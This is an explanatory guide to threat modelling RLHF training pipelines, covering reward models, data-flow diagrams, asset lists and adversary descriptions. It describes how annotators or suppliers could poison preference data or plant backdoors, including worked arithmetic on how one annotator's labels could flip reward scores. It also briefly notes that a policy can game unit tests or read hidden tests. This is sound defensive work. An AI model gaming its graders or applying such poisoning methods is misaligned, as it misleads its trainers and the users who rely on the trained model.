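# Threat modelling for RLHF training pipelines before implementation

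## What a threat model is and how RLHF training works

A threat model is a written analysis of what in a system needs protecting, who or what could harm it and how, and what the people responsible have decided to do in response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly according to people's recorded preferences. An RLHF pipeline is a software system with some unusual inputs, including the opinions of hired annotators, a starting model that another organisation trained, and code that the model writes during training. A team can write its threat model before it writes any of the pipeline's own code, when changing the design only requires editing a document.

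In a threat model, an asset is anything in the system whose secrecy, correctness or availability matters. An adversary is a person or organisation that deliberately tries to harm an asset. A threat is a specific way in which an asset could be harmed, whether or not an adversary causes it. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but adds that some parts of the security field use the word for the attacker.

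### The four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The four questions come from Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates their drafting to between 2006 and 2014. His 2008 magazine article still had a five-stage process, and the modern wording first appeared in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. In 2020 Shostack and other practitioners published the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of values and principles for the field. The Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* has the same questions, except that the last is whether we did a "good enough" job. Shostack thinks this change helps organisations that are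 just starting but loses some of the longer view.

Shostack deliberately words the question as what a team is "working on" rather than "building", because "building" brings in everything the organisation has already built, and the analysis then revisits old decisions. Teams often answer with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's outside parties, processes and data stores and the flows between them, but any picture that gets people to agree on what the system is will do.

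The question "What can go wrong?" is plain enough to answer without security training. This matters for RLHF because the people who know how a training run fails are mostly machine-learning researchers. Security engineers have checklists for this step, the best known being STRIDE, but participants don't need to know them.

A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it through a design change, transferring it to someone else, or accepting it. Shostack's example of removal is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which the company never uses again. Securing the pictures is a heavy burden, so the sensible response is to stop collecting them. A training team might drop a free-text comment box from its labelling tool for the same reason.

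Shostack first meant the last question as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find any threats, did we file tickets for them?) and later widened it to include whether the people involved found the exercise worth repeating. AI makes the question harder to answer. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that because language models give different outputs from one trial to the next, security assurances about them can only be statistical. This is true of the model but much less true of the pipeline around it. For example, an engineer can check in a minute whether the labelling vendor's account can overwrite last week's data.

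Shostack argues for threat modelling before implementation by analogy with the carpenter's rule of measuring twice and cutting once. He says that changes to file formats, log messages and interfaces force changes in everything that depends on them, and that problems found late leave fewer choices and lead to arguments about priority. He gives no figures, but RLHF offers a simple example. The planned record of a human judgement might have no field for who made it. Adding the field is easy at the planning stage, but once tens of thousands of judgements have arrived without it, nobody can identify and remove the work of one dishonest annotator.

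A threat model written before implementation is still provisional. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends early and frequent analysis that keeps up with changes in the design, and it treats documents as records of an understanding that people reach by talking to each other.

### Three meanings of "threat model"

Machine-learning papers use "threat model" much more narrowly than security teams, who use it for the document described so far. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should hold, typically assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Stating these conditions matters as much for science as for security, because if researchers say only that their defence "works", either no experiment can refute them or any experiment can. For example, researchers might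 claim that their image classifier withstands alterations up to a stated size, by a stated measure of size. An attack that succeeds under a different measure is still worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim, which covers only the stated measure.

Recent work still uses "threat model" in the narrow sense. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and rates measured under different threat models cannot be compared. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) describe adversaries by their objectives, knowledge and capabilities, then study what happens when two adversaries collude. For instance, one might tamper with the training data so that the other's later attack on the finished model works better.

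This sense leaves out whether anyone like the assumed adversary exists. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey that uses "threat model" and "attacker model" as synonyms, acknowledges that the attacker is hypothetical and may bear no relation to real-world attackers. A hypothetical attacker is enough for a paper, but a company has to decide which adversaries are plausible for its own pipeline and focus its limited effort on those.

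People who worry about AI itself also use "threat model" to mean an account of how an AI system could cause harm, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* describes the resulting confusion, in which some people who discuss "threat modeling machine learning" mean threats to the systems, some mean threats from the systems, and a few mean the threat to their jobs.

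From here on, "threat model" means the security team's document, and "adversary assumptions" means a paper's premises about an attacker. The document still draws on both of the other senses of "threat model", because it has to state adversary assumptions for every adversary it names and allow for harm from the model in training when no adversary is present.

### RLHF, step by step

Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant.

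The standard order of that work goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the model in detail.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, trainers collect prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it learned to predict web text. Trainers usually don't train the model to predict the prompts, so it learns to write replies and not questions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by their contractors. Training sets have since become larger and mostly synthetic. Tülu 3, an open recipe published by Lambert and others in 2024, used about a million examples, many of them generated by other companies' models.

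**Collecting comparisons.** Next, people judge the model's answers. Each comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better, and a large set of comparisons makes up the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A threat model has to account for this honest disagreement because it makes dishonest labels harder to notice.

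**Training the reward model.** The next stage of training needs a score for every answer the model tries, far more than people could read. A reward model does the scoring in their place. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer now puts out a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To get from comparisons to numbers, trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a judge prefers a to b:

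P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person would pick answer a about 82% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

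Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is −log P for the recorded choice. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose a and 1.70 if the annotator chose b. The correction to the gap between the two scores is about four and a half times as strong if the annotator chose b. Labels that the reward model rated as improbable therefore change it the most, whether they result from better judgement, a misclick or sabotage.

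A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly even when everyone is honest. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on.

**Reinforcement learning.** Now the language model itself goes back into training, and in this role it is called the policy. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds the training seeks the policy that maximises

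E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and answers. The policy is π, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, usually taken straight after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each of the policy's answers is under π than under π_ref, then average over the answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The trainers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. With β at 0.1, an answer that is 20 times more likely than under the reference carries a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of reward.

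The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Optimising hard enough against it will produce answers unlike any that annotators compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers are little better than guesses. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this over-optimisation. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to raise its score. But the penalty also preserves whatever the reference model does, so it offers no protection against faults that were there at the start.

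RLHF worked well enough to change the industry. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. However, Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

Not every team runs all four steps itself. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on comparisons and needs no reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, keeps reinforcement learning against a reward model but uses an openly available one with 8 billion parameters and collects no new human labels. Each choice changes the threat model. For example, a team that downloads its reward model no longer has to worry about its own annotators, but it is trusting the work of the annotators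 whose labels trained that model.

### Training with graders

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so training does not need human preferences. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A grader, such as a set of unit tests, replaces the reward model and rewards the policy when its attempt at a task passes the check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, describes the judge here as a program that checks whether the sums are correct or the tests passed, whereas the judge in preference tuning is a person or a small network that predicts human taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the approach the method of choice for drawing out reasoning ability.

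The policy answers a coding task with a program, and the training system has to run that program to test it. The system therefore repeatedly executes code that no person has read, inside a sandbox that is supposed to contain it. The sandbox, the tasks and any tools the policy may use make up its environment. Training runs can also be long. Lambert cites the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter open model, which took four weeks on 200 GPUs.

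*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the method removes the learned reward model, which could be gamed. However, the tests can be gamed too. If three test cases check a sorting function, a program that recognises those three inputs and returns the stored answers earns full marks without sorting anything. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It can happen without an adversary when the tests don't fully check for what the designers wanted.

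The distinction between graders and reward models is also no longer sharp. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concerns tasks that can only be partly checked, where a language model grades the policy's work against a written rubric. Because this grader is also a model, it makes errors as a reward model does.

Current runs often use both kinds of reward. Tülu 3 trained on about a million preference pairs and then on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, used graders for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for everything else. In 2026, several developers have moved to training specialist models separately and then using them all to teach a single final model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists. Lambert thinks recipes now vary more between laboratories than they used to.

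### The planned run

The running example is an invented company that plans to post-train an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 8 billion parameters, and the company will train it on 60,000 comparisons between answers. Of these, 50,000 will come from 200 annotators at a single labelling vendor, who contribute 250 each, and 10,000 will come from users of the company's product, who choose between two answers. The company will also train the model on 2,000 coding tasks, which unit tests grade in a sandbox. It plans to use an open-source training library on a rented GPU cluster and has not yet written any code.

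## Drawing the planned pipeline and listing what needs protecting

Before anyone writes code, a design document is the only description of the pipeline. Suppose the invented company's document describes four steps: the labelling vendor uploads comparisons to the company's storage, the company adds choices from product users, it trains a reward model, and it then trains the policy against the reward model and unit tests on a rented cluster. That is enough to draw a first data-flow diagram, and whoever draws it will soon find steps that the document left out.

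### From a design document to a diagram

Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines five elements. A process receives data and changes it or passes it on. A data store holds data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is a person, organisation or system outside the team's direct control. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these, and a trust boundary marks where the level of trust changes. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modelling for applications that contain language models, notes that drawing styles vary but all share the first four elements, so the team may have to add the trust boundaries itself.

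The team can go through the document and draw organisations and groups of people as external entities, verbs as processes, and anything that must be kept as a store. In doubtful cases, they can use a test from University of Minnesota course notes, which describe an external entity as something the system interacts with but its designers don't get to design. The vendor's labelling tool is external by this test, even though the company pays for the work.

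The team can check the diagram against a rule from Edinburgh Napier University teaching material that every data flow must go to or from a process. The first clause of the company's document breaks this rule because the vendor uploads comparisons straight into storage. The team adds an import process to receive the file and decide whether to accept it, and can now discuss what that process will check.

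The word "train" also covers several processes. According to *G-Core* (2025), which describes an RLHF training system, a typical trainer holds a policy, a reference model, one or more reward models and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. A separate program built for fast text generation usually produces the policy's answers, so the trainer must keep sending it new weights. Most systems also pass data and intermediate results through one central controller. Anyone who takes over that controller can alter prompts, answers and rewards together, so the drawing should show it separately.

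Deciding how finely to divide the system takes judgement. Microsoft's *Threat Model Analysis* recommends one diagram for each use scenario, with enough detail to understand the threats. The company might draw one for collecting comparisons, one for training, and one for evaluation and release. The table combines the main flows from all three.

| From → to | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
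| Answer generation → labelling vendor | Prompts, pairs of answers, annotator instructions | Company to vendor |
| Labelling vendor → import | 50,000 comparisons with annotator identifiers | Vendor to company |
| Product → import | 10,000 user choices and the conversations around them | Public to company |
| Model hub → download | Starting weights | Internet to company |
| Package registry → software build | Training library and its dependencies | Internet to company |
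| Comparison store → reward-model training | Accepted comparisons | Company to cluster |
| Answer generation → reward model → policy update | Answers and their scores | None (inside the cluster) |
| Answer generation → sandbox | Programs written by the policy | Cluster to sandbox |
| Sandbox → policy update | Test results and error messages | Sandbox to cluster |
| Policy update ↔ checkpoint store | Saved weights, out and back | Cluster to company, both ways |
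| Policy update → logging service | Prompts, answers, scores | Company to outside service |
| Evaluation → staff | Scores | None |
| Credential store → cluster jobs | Keys and access tokens | Company to cluster |
| Release → product | Finished weights | Training to production |

Two of these boundaries are unusual. The cluster provider owns the machines that run most of the processes, so its boundary goes around those processes, and the provider does not sit at the end of any one arrow. The sandbox boundary separates the company's systems from code that the company's own model wrote.

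Some experimental evidence supports working with a diagram. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 participants security tasks about an application made of many small services. Each participant worked both with and without diagrams, and correctness was 41% higher with them. The sample is small, and the participants were analysing an existing application, so it is still unclear whether a diagram drawn from a plan helps as much.

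A data-flow diagram also shows little about the order of events. O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* suggests sequence diagrams, which show interactions step by step, for seeing how a system's properties and the designers' assumptions change over time. They are useful for the comparison store, which has to accept new records during collection but shouldn't change once training starts.

### Flows that a first draft leaves out

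User feedback is part of a loop, even though it looks like a single arrow into the pipeline. The company's model writes the two answers that a user chooses between, and the choice then helps train the next model. A product user also has more control over each record than an annotator at the vendor does, because the user writes the prompt, while the annotator only chooses between answers to a prompt that the company supplied.

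**Logs** can leave the company without anyone planning it. TRL is an open-source library for this kind of training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an optional add-on that sends the model's answers to Weights & Biases or Comet, two outside services for tracking experiments. The add-on generates answers for every prompt in the evaluation dataset unless the engineer sets a lower number. Because it takes only two lines of code to switch on, an engineer can easily add it and forget to draw the logging arrow on the diagram.

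A training job saves checkpoints and, when it restarts after a failure, loads the most recent one. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint store can therefore replace the policy partway through the run.

People use evaluation scores to choose settings and to decide which checkpoint to release, but a first drawing often stops where the scores reach them. *Rufus-Air* scored its run on held-out prompts every five steps and released the model from iteration 29. An adversary who falsified such scores could change which model a company releases without changing any weights.

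**Credentials** carry no training data, so machine-learning diagrams tend to omit them. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* lists six core assets for a small classifier that recognises photographs of huskies. Three are everyday development tools and keys: a notebook for running code, a key for an image-search service, and the keys for logging in to machines. The planned RLHF run will need more keys because its jobs download weights, read comparisons, write checkpoints and perhaps send logs.

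### Assumptions for whatever is undecided

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document data flows and trust boundaries in the design phase, but its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that threat modelling works only when it describes the system as it really operates, and that design documents simplify. A team that hasn't written any code yet can follow both pieces of advice if it marks the guesses in its diagram and checks each one once the code exists. Microsoft also recommends listing what each component assumes about the others.

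Design documents are likely to be vaguest about the human side of the pipeline. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions designers face: how many annotators to hire, what qualifications to require, how to word their instructions, how to check their work, and how to combine their judgements when they disagree. Published technical reports often justify these choices only partially, or not at all. The company's list of what needs protecting might begin like this.

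| Working assumption | What changes if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting model already follows instructions | The company needs example answers, and whoever writes them becomes a new external entity |
| The company trains its own reward model | A model hub supplies the reward, and the company's annotators no longer determine it |
| Each comparison has an annotator identifier | Nobody can find and remove one person's work |
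| One annotator judges each pair | With three judgements per pair, 50,000 records cover only about 16,700 pairs, but two annotators can outvote a third |
| The sandbox has no network access | Programs written by the policy can reach the internet |
| Logs stay in company storage | An outside service holds prompts and answers |

The choice of reward model can move a trust boundary. If the company downloaded one, as *Rufus-Air* did, the rewards would depend on an outside model and on the hub that distributes it. An engineer could make this change by editing one string, because *grpo_trainer.py* in Hugging Face's TRL accepts the name of a model on the hub as its reward function. Each assumption therefore needs a named person to settle it, or an engineer might settle it by accident.

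### Assuming that the data is already compromised

The best-known official advice on trust boundaries in machine learning is older than most of today's RLHF pipelines. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019) for security design reviews at Microsoft, which still directs readers to it. They tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. An attacker who poisons the data alters or adds to it so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. They called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because teams lacked standard ways to detect or counter it and often trained on uncurated public data.

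One of their examples shows why the provider belongs in the assumption. A company trains models on oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. Attackers break into the website and can then poison the company's training data at will. Asking whether the website's owners can be trusted would not reveal the attack, because they have done nothing dishonest.

The assumption is meant to make the team ask whether it would notice poisoned records, and whether it could trace them to where they entered, quarantine them, and go back to an earlier model. It is only for planning, since a company that believed all its comparisons were false would have nothing to train on. Marshall and colleagues also ask whether data sources have any way to report a breach to the people who use their data.

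Corruption of the comparison data would be hard to notice in the planned run. A single vendor supplies five-sixths of the comparisons, so if someone corrupted the whole delivery, the company would have no sound majority to compare it with. The remaining sixth comes from the public, so the company would need a small set of comparisons labelled by its own staff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* includes agreement with such "gold" labels among the possible checks on annotators. The company would have to keep secret which items are gold, or a dishonest annotator could answer those honestly and falsify the rest.

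Adam Shostack, whose four questions structure most threat models, welcomed the guidance but had reservations. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), he was puzzled by its call to change how teams view trust boundaries. He thought this meant considering where training data comes from and noticing the boundaries there, which he would already do when tracking all trust boundaries. He also thought that a question such as whether a team trains on user-supplied inputs could become an instruction to draw a data-flow diagram that includes the training data.

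Shostack is right that the boundaries are ordinary. Still, the assumption makes the team plan for recovery after a boundary has failed, which a line on a diagram does not.

His objection about timing matters more for a pipeline that doesn't exist yet. Microsoft's long list of review questions reminded him of a security adviser who arrives just before launch. He reworded several questions in the future tense, asking for example how a team *will* know if someone tampers with its data, and added one about what the team will do to add each new data source. In the planned run, answering that question would require the company to treat the users' choices as a separate source instead of merging them into the vendor's file.

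Shostack also gives a good reason to mark an attacker's position on the diagram. A companion Microsoft document described an attack that adds noise to an X-ray image to change a model's prediction, and said the attacker needed no special privileges. In Shostack's sketch of how an X-ray system might work, an attacker could alter a copy of an image but would need permission to write it back into the store of clinical images. For the planned run, "an attacker flips labels" also leaves out the attacker's position. A person at the vendor can flip labels before delivery, and a person with access to the company's store can flip them after every import check has passed.

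### Eight types of asset and nine degrees of control

A trust boundary shows where an adversary might get in, but not how much control they gain. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, propose a way to describe this. The three Intel authors start from assets, and sort those of an AI system into eight types:

- inputs to the model;
- its outputs;
- details about the outputs, such as confidence scores;
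- datasets;
- model parameters, including weights and their updates;
- hyperparameters, the settings for data processing, model design and training;
- criteria for validating or monitoring the system;
- results of that validation or monitoring.

Security teams traditionally ask whether an adversary can harm an asset's confidentiality (here called secrecy), integrity (here called correctness) or availability. The Intel method divides secrecy into four read capabilities and correctness into four write capabilities, but does not divide availability.

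| Capability | What the adversary can do | In the planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read all of an asset | A cluster administrator copies every comparison |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | An annotator sees the 250 pairs assigned to them |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use | A competitor questions the finished model to learn about its training data |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | The cluster provider sees when jobs run |
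| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part | An intruder rewrites the comparison store |
| Make limited changes | Change a part, or change it under constraints | An annotator falsifies their own labels |
| Influence | Change it indirectly, through a related asset | The same annotator shifts the reward model's scores |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading the rest | A product user submits a choice |
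| Withhold | Prevent access to it | The vendor stops delivering |

The method assumes that a strong capability implies weaker ones. For example, it assumes that anyone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read and delete it. This isn't always true, since a storage account can have permission to overwrite files but not to read them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues chose cautious defaults so that a team starts with the weaker capabilities included and removes the ones it can rule out.

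An adversary who controls part of an asset usually has weaker control over the whole. For example, a dataset might combine one source that an adversary controls with another that the adversary cannot see. Labellers inspect the data by hand, so the adversary can make only changes that look normal. The adversary can only contribute records to the combined dataset, and cannot remove honest records that contradict them or find out how many there are.

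Control also weakens as it passes from one asset to those that depend on it. An adversary who can make arbitrary changes to a training dataset can influence the model but cannot choose its weights directly, because the training algorithm still computes them.

An adversary with less control does not necessarily do less harm. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an adversary can plant and use one just by contributing to the training data and later putting the trigger into an input. The adversary does not have to read anyone else's data or break into the developer's systems.

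The permissions available also change over the pipeline's life. Collecting data requires write access to the dataset, but a training job normally only needs to read it, so the company can give the job read-only access. This protects the stored comparisons from a compromised job, but not the copies in the job's memory. A tampered loading script could swap the preferred and rejected answers before they reach the reward model, and inspecting the stored data would not reveal the swap.

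For assets that come from outside the company, the team records what it assumes an adversary could already have done and justifies any limits on that assumption. The producer's reputation, a record of the asset's origin and extensive study by outside researchers can all count as reasons, but they don't support equally strong conclusions. If the starting weights match a fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) that the publisher posted, the company has good reason to think nobody altered them in transit, but the match gives no evidence about who contributed to the publisher's training data. Wide use is good evidence against obvious faults, but weaker evidence against a backdoor whose trigger ordinary users would never type.

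### How far one annotator's labels reach

For example, suppose one annotator at the vendor is dishonest. They can make limited changes to their own 250 labels. They choose which answer to mark as better, but they don't write the prompts or the answers, and the vendor might notice a strange enough pattern.

These labels make up about 0.4% of the 60,000 comparisons. The annotator can contribute them to the dataset but has no access to the other comparisons.

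The reward model is trained on the dataset, so the dishonest annotator influences it. The size of that influence depends on which pairs they label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of the labels on a group of similar pairs favours one kind of answer, training pushes the score gap on that group towards log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose honest annotators favour polite refusals over risky advice 80% of the time. The gap is then log 4, or about 1.39 in favour of refusing. If the dishonest annotator always picks the risky advice but supplies only 0.4% of the labels in this group, the gap falls to 1.37.

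Now suppose the vendor assigns work by subject, and all 250 labels fall in a group of 600 comparisons. The annotator then supplies about 42% of the group's labels. The share in favour of refusing falls to about 47%, the gap becomes −0.13, and the reward model scores the risky advice higher than refusing. The group makes up 1% of the dataset, so overall average accuracy would barely change. This calculation assumes that the reward model can distinguish the group from everything else, whereas a real model's scores would also reflect what it learned from other pairs. The result is still a good reason to include the vendor's method of assigning work in the list of assumptions.

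The policy depends on the reward model, so the annotator influences the policy too, but has less control over it than over earlier parts of the chain. The annotator cannot dictate what the policy writes, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and the unit tests score coding answers without the annotators' help. But the annotator's influence can affect more people at this stage, because the reward model scores answers to prompts the annotator never saw, and the finished policy answers every user of the product.

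### What each asset needs

Once the team has the diagram and the chain, it can list its assets and decide which property of each matters most. The second column gives the closest Intel type.

| Asset | Intel type | Matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Dataset | Correctness | The reward model learns false labels too, and honest disagreement hides them |
| Annotator instructions | No clear match | Correctness | One altered rule shifts all 200 annotators together, so they still agree with each other |
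| Prompts | Dataset | Correctness | They determine what the policy practises; prompts written by users also need secrecy |
| Reward model | Model parameters | Correctness | Its errors become the policy's goals |
| Policy weights | Model parameters | Correctness | Users receive whatever behaviour they contain |
| Reference weights | Model parameters | Correctness | The penalty at each update depends on them; the original is already public |
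| Graders | Validation criteria | Correctness | A grader that passes faulty programs rewards the policy for writing them |
| Hidden tests | Validation criteria | Secrecy | A policy that can read the tests can write programs that merely return the expected answers |
| Settings such as β | Hyperparameters | Correctness | A wrong value can change the whole run without causing an error message |
| Evaluation sets | Dataset | Secrecy | If the questions leak into training, high scores no longer show ability |
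| Evaluation results | Validation results | Correctness | Staff use them to choose settings and the final checkpoint |
| Training logs | Monitoring results | Secrecy | They copy prompts and answers to a place with different access rules |
| Access logs | No clear match | Correctness | The company needs them to establish who changed a file |
| Credentials | No clear match | Secrecy | Anyone who has a key can use all the access it grants |
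| Compute | No clear match | Availability | The run stops without it |

β shows how a small error can spread. Someone who types 0.01 instead of 0.1 cuts the penalty for moving away from the reference model to a tenth. The training job will run normally, and the reward may even climb faster than expected.

A team that protects only its labels would miss problems with its prompts, which can harm a model even when nobody has tampered with them. *Rufus-Air* reports that training on the unfiltered prompts of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, noticeably worsened the model's other abilities, especially coding.

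Annotator instructions are an easily overlooked security asset, and one large vendor has already exposed them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a Business Insider investigation which found that the labelling company Scale AI kept client material in public Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. Some of the files were also editable. The table lists correctness first because an edited manual could lead honest annotators to produce poisoned data, whereas a leaked one helps a competitor.

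Availability comes first in only one row, although deleting the comparisons would also be costly. Embrace The Red rated the deletion of training images in the husky project as a low risk because they could be downloaded again. The company can also download its starting weights again, but to replace the comparisons it would have to pay 200 people to repeat their work.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, December 2025) contains a more general asset table. Its five categories are data, model artefacts, the interfaces through which people reach a model, the software supply chain, and operational records. The data category includes "RLHF preference logs", so comparisons appear in both tables. The table also lists checkpoint weights, which would cover the policy and the reward model.

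However, the table has no entries for annotator instructions, graders, hidden tests or training settings. It also classes adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, as data, although they need the same protection as other weights. These gaps are understandable in a table meant for machine learning in general, but a team that copied it for RLHF would miss several assets that determine the reward.

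Foundjem and colleagues also list third-party libraries, container images (packaged copies of software and everything it needs to run) and the configuration of automated builds, which the company's list omits. The planned run depends on all of these, so the company should add them, with correctness as the main concern. It should also add their "lineage store", a record of which data and code produced which model. Without that record, the company could find a dishonest annotator's 250 labels and still not know which of its models were trained on them.

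## Who might interfere with training, and what each can reach

The phrase "a dishonest annotator" is too vague for an engineer to design import checks from. The checks depend on how many comparisons the annotator labels, whether they can see how their labels affect the model, and whether they know how the company looks for cheating. Adversary assumptions specify these details in advance.

### A seven-part description

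A paper by Duddu and colleagues, mainly about collusion, includes a template for describing an adversary in seven parts. Here is the template filled in for one malicious annotator at the labelling vendor.

| Part | What it records | The annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The intended attack, such as poisoning, a backdoor or copying the model | Poisoning: make the policy prefer risky advice to refusing on one subject |
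| Role | The adversary's place, or places, in the pipeline | Data owner, meaning a source of raw data |
| Capability | Honest-but-curious (follows the procedure but uses whatever they can see) or malicious (departs from it) | Malicious: records choices they don't believe |
| Optimisation | Adaptive (changes the attack in response to the model's outputs) or non-adaptive | Non-adaptive, if labelling ends before training starts |
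| Knowledge of the model | None, black-box (outputs only), grey-box (also the architecture and training configuration) or white-box (also the weights) | None of the reward model or the policy in training |
| Interaction | No queries to the model, one, a fixed number or unlimited | None during training |
| Knowledge of the data | How far the adversary's own data overlaps with the training data, and whether they have correct answers for testing the attack | Partial overlap: 250 of the 60,000 comparisons |

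Some of these entries depend on choices the company hasn't made yet. For example, if it collects comparisons in two rounds and uses answers from a partly trained policy in the second, the annotator would see how the model had changed since the first round and could adapt. A single round prevents this, but the comparisons would then include none of the answers the policy learns to write later.

The "capability" entry also affects which checks are useful. Tests of label quality, for example, would not detect an honest-but-curious annotator who labels every pair carefully but sells what they learn about the company's prompts to a competitor.

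Duddu and colleagues assume that every adversary knows the defences, as is normal in security research. For the planned run, this means assuming that annotators know the company checks their work against gold comparisons, but not which comparisons are gold.

Duddu and colleagues tested their template by using it to describe published attacks, including those in 53 papers on poisoning and backdoors. This is good evidence that the template covers what researchers assume about attackers. But it has no entry for an attacker's money or motive, and a company needs to know both to judge who is likely to attack.

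### The eight roles in an RLHF pipeline

The paper's eight roles are data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. They fit RLHF fairly well, but a product user is both a data owner and a client, because the same person supplies training data and queries the model. The operator of a rented training cluster also has no exact counterpart. The closest role is the service provider, which in the paper runs the finished model for clients.

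The aims in this table are judgements about the invented company, and another company's list would differ.

| Who (role in the paper) | Access | Likely aim | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator (data owner) | Their own 250 pairs and the instructions | Get paid without reading the answers, or steer the model on one subject | They don't choose the pairs, and gold comparisons may expose them |
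| Labelling vendor (data provider) | All 50,000 of its comparisons, and who made each one | Bill for human work that a language model did | The contract, gold comparisons, and the loss of a customer |
| Product user (data owner and client) | Their own prompts and choices; answers from the current model | Make the model praise or disparage something | All users together supply only 10,000 comparisons |
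| Library maintainer (code provider) | Whatever the training job can read or write | Steal credentials from everyone who installs the library | Other people can read the code, and the maintainer knows little about this run |
| Base-model supplier (model provider) | The starting weights and the data behind them | Plant a backdoor that survives further training | They can't see the company's data or change a file it has already downloaded |
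| Cluster operator (closest to service provider) | The machines, including data in memory | Copy data or weights | The contract, and the operator's own controls over its staff |
| Employee (model trainer or model owner) | Code, settings, checkpoints and credentials | Settle a grievance, or sell data | Reviews by colleagues, separate permissions and access logs |
| Customer (client) | Answers from the finished model | Copy the model, or recover its training data | They arrive after training and can only send queries |

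How much of the training an adversary can interfere with has little to do with their interest in the company. The library maintainer could interfere with the whole training job despite probably never having heard of the planned run, while each annotator knows the run well but supplies only 0.4% of the comparisons.

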